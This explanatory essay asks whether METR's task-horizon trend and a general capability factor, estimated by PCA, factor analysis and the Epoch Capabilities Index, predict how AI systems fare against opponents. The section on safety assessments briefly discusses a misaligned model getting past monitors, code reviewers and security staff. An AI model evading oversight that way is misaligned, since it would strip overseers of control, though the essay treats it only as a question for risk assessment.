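# Do task-horizon trends predict how AI systems perform against opponents? The case for and against a general capability factor

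## What would it mean for task-horizon trends to predict performance against opponents?

Researchers track progress in AI mostly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. One benchmark may contain biology exam questions and another bugs from real software, and a model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. Scores on different benchmarks tend to be correlated. For example, a model that scores higher than others in mathematics will probably score higher in programming too, even though the two tests share no questions. The general capability factor is the single unobserved quantity that best accounts for this correlation. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, is one attempt to measure it.

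METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with 50% probability. A task's length is the time a human expert takes to do it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The task-horizon trend is this growth in the longest measured horizon as newer models are released.

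In nearly all of these tests, nobody is trying to make the model fail. But much of what people hope or fear AI will do, such as bargaining, trading, breaking into a defended network, or slipping past a monitor, involves an opponent. If the general capability factor also governs how well models do in those settings, the task-horizon trend would predict how AI will fare against people and other AI systems.

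### How METR computes a time horizon

The original study used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and speeding up a trading tool by writing code for graphics processors takes eight hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and uses the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts as each task's length. Each model then tries each task several times, and a program marks every run as a success or a failure.

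Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve to that decline, separately for each model:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do a task, $p$ is the probability that the model succeeds, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls with each doubling of task length. Fitting picks the $h$ and $\beta$ that best match the model's successes and failures. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the time horizon.

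Suppose a hypothetical model has $h$ = 60 minutes and $\beta$ = 0.6. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the quantity in the exponent is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the predicted success rate is 77%. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, and the predicted rate is 23%. For 80% reliability, the task has to be about 2.3 doublings shorter than the horizon, or 12 minutes. This fivefold gap is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter than those at 50%.

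Descriptions of the horizon are often less precise than the calculation. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, for instance, describes it as the longest task a model can complete, but models fail at many shorter tasks and succeed at some longer ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures task difficulty in human hours, not how long a model can work unattended, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Length also refers to one connected piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks.

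Rating each model with a single number makes sense only if broadly the same tasks are hard for different models. This is more or less true, as Kwa and colleagues report an average correlation of about 0.73 between the sets of tasks that different models complete.

Equal steps on the time-horizon scale are not always equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It mostly does, but it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They also point out that the fit does not use release dates. The exponential trend is a pattern observed when the fitted horizons are plotted against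 those dates, and nothing in the method guarantees that it will continue.

### What an opponent changes

Suppose a model has to find a flaw in a server that nobody is watching. The task may be very hard, but the server stays the same however many times the model tries, and a failed attempt only wastes time. A human expert can attempt the same task, and its length is the number of hours the expert needs.

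If an administrator is defending the target, the model's first scan shows up in a log. The administrator blocks the address it came from, patches the most exposed program and perhaps plants a fake password file to see who opens it. The model then has to work out what the administrator has noticed, choose moves that reveal little, and abandon a plan that was sound ten minutes earlier. Adversarial performance is how well a system achieves its aim when another agent is choosing actions to defeat it.

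A task's subject matter does not determine whether it involves an opponent. METR's suite includes cybersecurity, but METR describes its tasks as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. Breaking into a system that no one is defending is closer to solving a very hard puzzle. Five tasks in the 2025 results did involve writing code robust to an adversary, but they are a small share of the suite. Kwa and colleagues also list dealing with other agents among the ways in which realistic work differs from their tasks, and they say such differences cast doubt on whether the rapid gains will generalize.

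The time a task takes a human also stops being a fixed measure of difficulty when there is an opponent. An expert might get into the server in three hours if the administrator is careless and never get in if the administrator is good. The chance of success depends on the model, the setting and the opponent together, so a measure of adversarial performance has to account for who the opponent was, as ratings in contests such as chess do by comparing players with one another. Opponents also improve, so if the administrator has an AI assistant as good as the attacker's, both sides can become much more skilled while the share of successful break-ins stays flat.

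### The inference in four premises

The step from software tasks to general capability is already there, hedged, in a footnote by Kwa and colleagues. They note that their forecasts concern only software and research tasks, and then add that, given past correlations between areas of AI performance, a system with a one-month horizon "may be significantly generally capable". To get from there to opponents takes four premises:

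1. Models' scores on different benchmarks share one general capability factor.
2. Time horizon tracks that factor.
3. Adversarial performance tracks it too.
4. These relations stay stable as models improve.

Without a shared factor, the task horizon would not be a proxy for general capability. It might still predict results in a particular contest, because both could depend on, say, carrying out a long series of steps without a mistake. But each such link would need its own evidence, and predicting results well in poker would give no reason to expect the same in negotiation.

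If a shared factor exists but time horizon does not track it, the trend describes progress in software work and little else, and general capability could be growing faster or slower than the trend suggests. METR's follow-up work found similar exponential trends in other domains but quite different absolute horizons, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. This gives some support for a common rate of growth but none for a common horizon length.

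The premise about adversarial performance starts with the least support, though there is a plausible case for it. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth of horizons mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. All of these would also help against the administrator, since the model still has to find the flaw. But the benchmarks barely test the other skills involved, such as guessing another agent's intentions, hiding one's own and being unpredictable. If those skills decide most contests, and models differ in them for reasons unrelated to their benchmark scores, then skill against opponents is a separate dimension. Models could keep improving on every benchmark while people still fooled them easily, or a model could become formidable against people in a way its horizon did not predict.

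Stability matters because a forecast applies relations found among past models to future ones. Those relations could change if developers trained heavily on contests, which would raise adversarial performance without changing the task horizon much, or if opponents learned how the models usually behave. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a safety assessment by the developer of the Claude models, lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". Measurement is another problem. METR warns that its horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from November 2026 on models' ability to speed up AI research, reported that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

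Time horizon and adversarial performance can each correlate fairly strongly with a general capability factor without correlating with each other. Suppose time horizon correlates with the factor at 0.8 and adversarial performance correlates with it at 0.6. The correlation between the two measures could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.96. It would be 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 if the variation that the factor leaves unexplained in one measure were uncorrelated with the unexplained variation in the other. So unless both measures correlate very strongly with the factor, evidence for each correlation separately cannot replace a direct comparison of time horizons with results against opponents.

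### Three strengths of prediction

"Predict" can mean several things here, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

A modest claim is that, of two models available at the same time, the one with the longer time horizon will usually win more often against the same opponents. Almost any two quantities that grow with release date will correlate across models from several years, so a strong correlation in a pool running from GPT-3 to the present may show only that newer models have longer horizons and win more often. A fairer test compares models of about the same age.

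A different claim is that as horizons lengthen, results against a fixed set of opponents will improve at a predictable rate. This could hold even if horizons fail to rank models correctly against opponents, for example if developers differ in how much they train for negotiation while the field as a whole keeps advancing. The original study contains a rough parallel. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, including whether the environment changes while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but performance improved at a similar pace on both. Opponents might likewise lower performance without changing how fast it improves. That would need to be tested, since a changing environment is a much milder challenge than an opponent who changes it on purpose.

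The most demanding claim is that AI will match a particular professional negotiator or security team by a given year. Such a date depends on the level of the horizon, which is itself uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the ordinary spread between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues estimated, that would move the predicted date by about eight months.

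The choice of which humans to compare against matters even more. In a small set of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. By the same arithmetic, switching from one group to the other moves the date when a model "matches" humans by roughly 16 to 28 months, even on tasks with no opponent. Predicting when a model would match an opponent also requires converting hours of work into odds of winning. A model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take an expert eight hours, but the fitted curve doesn't estimate how often that model would beat the expert in a contest.

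### Why safety assessments depend on the answer

In October 2026, three METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on safeguards or alignment training. The review was relatively lightweight and drew only on Anthropic's internal report. A year earlier, METR (2025) had also relied partly on limited capabilities when it judged the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 to be low.

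The argument relies heavily on limited capability, partly because it is hard to measure what a model would try to do. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for testing whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

A model working against its developer would face opponents, because it would have to get past monitoring software, code reviewers and security staff who would respond to whatever they noticed. Anthropic's argument begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation the company lists is that those capabilities might be stronger than it believes. A short time horizon is evidence against strong covert capabilities only to the extent that skill at evading people rises with skill at software tasks.

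## How is one capability score computed from many benchmarks, and how well does it fit?

Researchers looking for a general capability factor start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They try to replace each row with a single number while losing as little information as possible. Principal component analysis (PCA) and factor analysis do this using the correlations between benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead fits a curve to each benchmark, so it still works when most of the table is empty.

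### From a table of scores to a principal component

Benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how widely their scores spread, so the first step is usually to standardise each benchmark's scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, which gives every benchmark a variance of 1. The correlation between two benchmarks is then the average, over all models, of the product of each model's two standardised scores. It is close to 1 if the same models do well on both benchmarks and close to 0 if the two sets of scores are unrelated.

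Suppose that every pair of three benchmarks correlates at 0.8. The correlation matrix is

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The 1s on the diagonal are the variances of the three benchmarks, so there is a total variance of 3 to explain. PCA finds the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise anyone could raise the variance by using bigger weights. The three benchmarks are interchangeable here, so the best weights are equal, at about 0.58 each. The variance of the weighted sum is then

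$$\frac{3 + 6 \times 0.8}{3} = 2.6$$

because each variance counts once and each of the three correlations counts twice. This sum is the first principal component, and it explains 2.6/3, or 87%, of the variance. Two further components, uncorrelated with the first, have a variance of 0.2 each. Papers usually call these variances eigenvalues.

If the pairs correlate at only 0.3, the first component has a variance of 1.6 and still explains 53%. Even three unrelated benchmarks would give 33%, so 53% is weaker evidence of a common factor than it sounds. For $p$ benchmarks that all correlate at $r$, the share is

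$$\frac{1 + (p-1)r}{p}$$

and it falls towards $r$ as $p$ grows. With correlations of 0.3, ten benchmarks give 37% and forty give 32%.

The first component can therefore explain a very large share of the variance when there are few benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a share of 90%, but it used only 19 models and five benchmarks. The five did not include MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, whose scores had almost no correlation (0.04) with those on the programming test HumanEval. Adding MMLU-Pro could have lowered the share noticeably.

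In real data the correlations are unequal, and the weights show which benchmarks contribute most. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) gives the weights from a PCA of the data behind the ECI. The weights are all positive and fairly even. Among the dozen benchmarks that make up 80% of the total, they range from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, down to 0.19 for the hardest problems in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. No single subject dominates, as one would expect of a general factor. The component explains about half of the variance.

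### What factor analysis does differently

PCA describes the scores as they are, including whatever is peculiar to one benchmark. Factor analysis starts from a hypothesis about where the scores come from. With a single factor, the standardised score $z_b$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$z_b = \lambda_b\, g + e_b$$

where $g$ is the model's level on the unobserved factor, $\lambda_b$ is the benchmark's loading, and $e_b$ is everything specific to that benchmark, such as an odd answer format or mistakes in the answer key. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, two benchmarks correlate only because both depend on $g$, and their correlation is the product of their loadings.

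In the example with correlations of 0.8, each loading must be the square root of 0.8, or about 0.89. The factor then explains 80% of the variance, compared with 87% for the first principal component. With correlations of 0.3, the factor explains 30% and the component 53%. With no correlation, they explain 0% and 33%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, describes PCA algebraically as a factor model with the error term set to zero, so any quirk of a single benchmark must be included in the capability estimates.

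In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) ran both methods on the same table of 60 models and 44 tasks. Past the first dimension, the results had limited resemblance, with model rankings along matching dimensions correlating at only 0.49 to 0.73.

Neither method determines how many factors to keep, because adding another will always explain a bit more of the variance. Researchers often decide with parallel analysis. They generate many tables of random numbers with the same number of rows and columns as the real one, compute the eigenvalues of each, and keep only the real components whose eigenvalues are larger than chance would produce. In *One Capability or Many* (2026), a study of frontier models, the first component had an eigenvalue of 9.53, while those from random tables rarely exceeded 1.79. It explained 79.4% of the variance, and no other component passed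 the test. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) also found one very large component, which explained almost 70% of the variance, but up to three components were larger than chance would produce.

Parallel analysis can also miss a real skill if it is closely related to a stronger one. For example, three benchmarks might test mathematics and three programming, with each loading 0.9 on its own skill and the two skills correlating at 0.6. Benchmarks for the same skill then correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and benchmarks for different skills at 0.81 × 0.6 = 0.49. The first component explains 68% of the variance. The second, which is the difference between mathematics and programming, has an eigenvalue of about 1.16. With fewer than a hundred models, chance can produce a second component of that size, so an analyst would probably report one factor instead of two.

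### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

PCA needs a complete table of scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four in five cells were empty. No benchmark is useful over the whole history of the field. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, and recent models would get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading.

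The ECI handles this by giving every model a capability $C_m$ and every benchmark a difficulty $D_b$ on the same scale. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ determines how fast the score rises with capability. The curve has the same shape as METR's, but Epoch infers difficulty from the scores alone instead of from human working times. Chess ratings also work this way, with the opponent's strength in place of difficulty. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed* (2026), a meta-analysis of robotics benchmarks, explains that versions without a slope assume that a given gap in capability changes the score equally on every benchmark.

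Benchmarks differ a lot in how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, with the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and one with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark is good at separating models near its difficulty but almost useless for the rest, which all score near 0% or 100%.

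Models that have taken both old and new benchmarks link the difficulties of the two. Suppose model A took only an old benchmark and scored 50%, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scored 88% on the old benchmark and 12% on a new one. If both slopes are 0.1, B is 20 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and 20 points below the new one's. Model C took only the new benchmark and scored 50%, so its capability equals the new benchmark's difficulty. That puts C 40 points above A, though they have no benchmark in common.

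The comparison between A and C depends entirely on B. If B's developer had trained it on questions much like those in the old benchmark, its 88% would be too high for its general level, and the gap between A and C would come out too large. The comparison also assumes that the two benchmarks measure the same capability, which is the single-factor hypothesis. In real data, many models overlap between benchmarks, and Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, so one odd result distorts the estimates less. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because a score near either end gives little information about the model's capability. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

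Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale of the index. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. A 10-point gap anywhere on the scale is half the distance between those two models. One more point multiplies the odds of success (the score divided by its shortfall from 100%) by about 1.08 on WeirdML and 1.23 on ARC-AGI. An ECI of 140 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores, and Epoch warns that other quantities need not rise in step with the index. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

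Ho and colleagues compared the scores that the formula implies with the actual scores. On average, the formula accounted for 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. They had fitted the formula to these same scores, so the percentages show how well one number summarises known results, not how well it predicts new ones. The errors varied by model family. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability implied on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires understanding images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

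The fit is weakest for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Most models score close to zero on them, where the curve is nearly flat, and Ho and colleagues think this probably makes the difficulty estimates for these benchmarks too high. The weighting of benchmarks is also partly arbitrary, because splitting one into two halves would roughly double its influence.

Epoch's formula requires scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch excludes benchmarks that rate models by pairing them with each other, such as WebDev Arena, where people compare websites built by two models. This exclusion matters for predicting performance against opponents, because hardly any of the data behind a model's ECI comes from contests. Models with a high ECI could still do well in them.

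### How much of the variation one factor explains

In an early large study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) took results for open models from a public leaderboard in March 2024 and removed near-copies, which cut 3,862 entries to 591 models. Scores on the 12 tests, mostly from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, correlated with each other at 0.73 on average. Tests of human mental ability usually correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50.

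The factor model that fitted the correlations had a general factor behind all 12 tests and a smaller factor for tests of knowledge and reading. The general factor explained about 66% of the variance. A model with only one factor fitted badly, although parallel analysis had suggested one factor. A model borrowed from human psychology, with separate factors for reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics, also fitted badly. The AI models tested are now very old, so the study is mainly of historical interest, but it shows that a large general factor was present well before current AI models.

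Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a similar pattern in newer data from 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

Epoch also compared benchmarks in pairs, using only how each one ranked the models so that differently shaped score curves would not distort the result. The median rank correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Models' ranking in coding therefore predicts their ranking in mathematics almost as well as a second mathematics test does. These correlations are probably the most direct evidence for a general factor, because they do not depend on the choice of factor model.

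| Study | Data | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 open models, 12 tests | Factor analysis, with one general and one narrower factor | General factor explains 66% of total variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis, with one factor | 75% of total variance |
| *One Capability or Many* | Frontier models | PCA | 79% of total variance |
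| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | PCA | 90% of total variance |
| Epoch AI, PCA | Models with at least 8 scores, benchmarks from 2023 onwards | PCA after filling in missing scores | About half of total variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 open models, 19 parts of one benchmark | Factor analysis, with five factors | Largest factor explains 72% of shared variance |
| Epoch AI, correlations | Benchmarks with at least 5 models in common | Rank correlations | Median 0.73 overall, 0.68 across categories, 0.79 within them |

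The percentages differ partly because they were calculated differently, so they can't be compared directly as measures of how general capability is. Kearns's 72% is a share of the variance that the five factors explain together, while the other percentages are shares of all the variance. The choice of method also changes the result. By the formula for equal correlations, a PCA of Ilić and Gignac's tests would give about 75% instead of 66% from the same data.

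The choice of tests also affects the result. Three of the 12 scores that Ilić and Gignac used came from knowledge questions in MMLU and correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were nearly the same test counted three times. Epoch's PCA covered a wider mix, including tests where models operate a computer or interpret video, which is probably one reason its share was lower. Epoch also had to fill in missing scores by copying from the most similar models, which could push the share up or down.

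How well one score fits may depend most on the range of models tested. Suppose that general capability varies between models with a variance of 4, and that each benchmark adds its own variation with a variance of 1. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Among models released within the same few months, general capability varies less. If its variance is 1, the same benchmarks correlate at 0.5, and the share of variance explained by the first component of three benchmarks drops from 87% to 67%. Epoch raises this problem with its own data. METR's time-horizon results run from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, whereas Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, which makes a weak correlation with other benchmarks more likely.

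A large first component also doesn't have to be *general* capability. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models on creative tasks in six domains, and one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance. After the researchers removed the part that a measure of abstract reasoning could predict, a single factor still accounted for 76.8% of the remaining variance. Some of this may be general capability that the reasoning measure missed. But any set of similar tests tends to produce a strong first factor, and only a varied set can show that the factor extends beyond one kind of test.

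### Several skills and a general factor at once

Some studies report several factors, which seems to contradict these results. Kearns summarises a 2023 study in which Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 34 tasks and found three factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Comprehension, the largest, accounted for only 33% of the shared variance. The models dated from June 2021 to January 2023, and there were so few of them that the fit fell well short of the usual standards.

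But the three factors were correlated. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling, and the tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. When skills correlate, one can apply factor analysis again, to the skills instead of the tests, and find a more general factor behind them. The same data can therefore support both three factors and one general factor. In the earlier example, where mathematics and programming correlated at 0.6, a general factor with a loading of about 0.77 on each skill would account for the correlation and leave each skill some variation of its own.

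If benchmarks measure their category's skill about equally well, the correlation between skills in different categories is Epoch's median correlation between benchmarks across categories (0.68) divided by the median within categories (0.79), or about 0.86. This estimate is crude because it relies on medians and broad categories, but it suggests that mathematical and coding ability overlap heavily without being identical.

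Maimon and colleagues extracted eight skills from the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks, including everyday language understanding, reading long documents, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. They required these skills to be uncorrelated, which is a legitimate way to make factors easier to interpret but prevents a general factor from showing up as a correlation between skills. Any general factor would instead be spread across the eight skills.

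Maimon and colleagues also used a generous rule for choosing the number of factors. It kept factors with eigenvalues above 1, up to a threshold for total variance explained. In random data with 60 rows and 44 columns, the largest eigenvalue would typically be above 3, so some weaker factors might not have survived parallel analysis. But all eight factors reappeared when 30% of the models were left out at random, which is hard to explain if they were only noise. In a comparison of only 13 models, the average of a model's eight skill scores correlated at 0.73 with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers they prefer. A plain average of the task scores did better, at about 0.86, so splitting performance into skills described the models in more detail but didn't improve their overall ranking.

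*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six structures on more than 4,000 open models, using answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. Among them were one factor for everything, a separate and unrelated factor for each benchmark, and a general factor combined with a smaller one for each benchmark. The combined structure gave the best balance between reproducing the correlations, which it did about as well as the alternatives, and predicting held-out answers, where it was among the best. The unrelated factors also predicted held-out answers well, but they reproduced the correlations worst because they imply that different benchmarks don't correlate.

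Even so, the general factor is an imprecise way to pick the best models. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by it instead of by their leaderboard average, the two rankings correlated at 0.86. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% did. Comparisons between leading models depend heavily on how the factor is computed, even if everyone agrees that it exists.

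### Is the factor only model size?

Larger models usually do better on most tests, so a factor that accounts for scores rising together might measure little more than size. Kearns argues that this has happened in earlier studies. Psychologists say a test has construct validity when its scores are evidence of the capability it is supposed to measure. If the factor is a proxy for the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a neural network), it describes how a model was built and gives no separate information about what the model can do.

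Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language puzzles. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and model size explained about 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns then assumed instead that size influences several separate capabilities, that those capabilities determine the scores along a logistic curve, and that each puzzle type has its own error. Under these assumptions, no single factor dominated, and the three main factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

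This split came almost entirely from replacing straight lines with curves, rather than from including size. When Kearns used the logistic curve but left size out, the shares were 41%, 37% and 14%. Kearns's factors can also correlate with one another, so a more general factor could still lie behind the two large ones. Curves do not always reduce the first component's share, which rose in *One Capability or Many* after a similar transformation of the scores.

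The statistical evidence for the new structure is mixed. It did better on measures that combine fit with simplicity, and slightly worse on measures of fit alone. Kearns also hid one puzzle type at a time and compared the new structure's predictions with those from the PCA step used in observational scaling laws, which predict new scores from old ones. The average squared error was 1.16 for the new structure and 1.47 for PCA, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

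A simpler calculation in the same thesis is more informative. Kearns used model size to predict each score, then measured the correlations between the prediction errors. If size fully explained why scores correlate, the errors would be uncorrelated. Instead, the average correlation between puzzle types fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, and the variance explained by the first factor fell from 62% to 49% (eigenvalues of 11.70 and 9.34 out of a possible 19). Size accounts for a substantial part of the factor, but a model that beats others of its size on one puzzle type still tends to beat them on the rest, perhaps because it had better training data or more training.

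Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor rose steadily with model size after they controlled for the model's submitter and tuning. The factors specific to single benchmarks mostly did not, except for knowledge, the main exception. They treat this as a result about scaling, not a fault in the factor, which seems right if size helps make models capable. The factor partly measures size, which may not matter for forecasting what the next, larger model can do. It is a bigger problem when comparing two models of similar size, because much of what made the factor look strong is then the same for both. Both studies used open models with published parameter counts. Developers of the leading commercial models mostly keep theirs secret, so outsiders can't run the same check on the models that set the task-horizon trend.

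## Does the shared factor reflect one ability, or many trained at once?

Benchmark scores rise and fall together across models, but PCA cannot show why. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce this pattern. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes completely different work. Developers do all of this work because customers want models that can do many things, so the scores still rise together.

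The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo was better than any human at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of loosely filtered web text, and this was enough to beat specialised programs on many language tasks.

The two explanations differ most over skills that nobody has trained or measured. Suppose no developer has worked on bluffing. In the deep world, models should still get better at bluffing as their general capability grows, so trends on ordinary tasks would predict the improvement. In the contingent world, bluffing would improve only once a developer trained it, and it could then improve quickly with no change in benchmark scores. Burnham expects capabilities to keep growing broadly even in the contingent world, but only as long as developers can afford each improvement.

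### Why benchmark correlations fit both explanations

Suppose a developer in the contingent world splits a budget $b$ equally between separate programmes for mathematics and coding. Each skill then equals $b$ plus some luck of its own. In the deep world, each skill equals the general ability $g$ plus some noise. The equations differ only in the letter, so factor analysis produces the same result for both. If the developer cut the coding programme and kept the mathematics one, coding would stall in the contingent world but keep improving in the deep one. Leaderboards contain few such cases, because most leading developers try to make their models good at everything.

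Release dates can create a factor in the same way. Suppose two skills each equal a model's release date plus independent noise with a variance of 1, and neither skill affects the other. If the sample covers many years and the date has a variance of 9, the two skills correlate at 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. Among models released close together, with a date variance of 0.25, they correlate at only 0.2. With four benchmarks like this, the first principal component would explain about 92% of the variance in the sample with the wide range of dates and 40% in the one with the narrow range.

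In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute divided 2019 to 2025 into four periods and ran a separate PCA on each. The benchmarks were MMLU, HumanEval and two mathematics tests.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
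| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the fall from 92% to 64% to developers beginning to specialise, for instance in models that reason at length before they answer. He also warns that the last period has only four models, too few for a statistical test. The 64% means little because chance could produce it too. When he shuffled the scores of seven models on the same benchmarks, the first component still reached 64% about one time in twenty, and with four models it would do so far more often.

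The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is also uncertain. With eight models, a correlation of 0.90 between two benchmarks has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.53 to 0.98, which easily includes the next period's average of 0.73. When Krakauer added models one by one without dropping the old ones, the share stayed above 90%. The general factor may have weakened in 2024, but these data aren't enough to show that it did.

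A better test is to remove the date effect before running the PCA. Krakauer did this by fitting a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and subtracting it. On a set of five benchmarks, this reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, but every pair of benchmarks was still positively correlated.

*One Capability or Many* applied the same idea to 96 frontier model configurations from a leaderboard in July 2026. Release date explained about half of the variation in the first factor. Adjusting for it lowered the factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the confidence interval for the change ran from a 5-point increase to a 33-point decrease. Counting each base model once, rather than once per reasoning setting, gave a drop of 24 points. Parallel analysis still kept one factor after the adjustment.

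So release dates make the factor look stronger, but they probably don't create all of it. If a deep ability has grown over time, adjusting for release date removes part of that ability along with everything else that changed. The adjustment also misses differences in developers' budgets between models released in the same month, which would make the models' skills correlate even if no single ability underlies them.

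### Claudiness and other departures from a single factor

If developers improve separate abilities, their different priorities should show up in the scores. Burnham found possible evidence of this in the second principal component of Epoch's data. The component gives positive weights to benchmarks where models do simulated office work, operate a computer or build a factory in a video game. It gives negative weights to benchmarks that test image and video understanding and to the hardest FrontierMath problems. A colleague recognised this list as a description of Claude, so Burnham calls the component "Claudiness". The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models from 2024 and 2025, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

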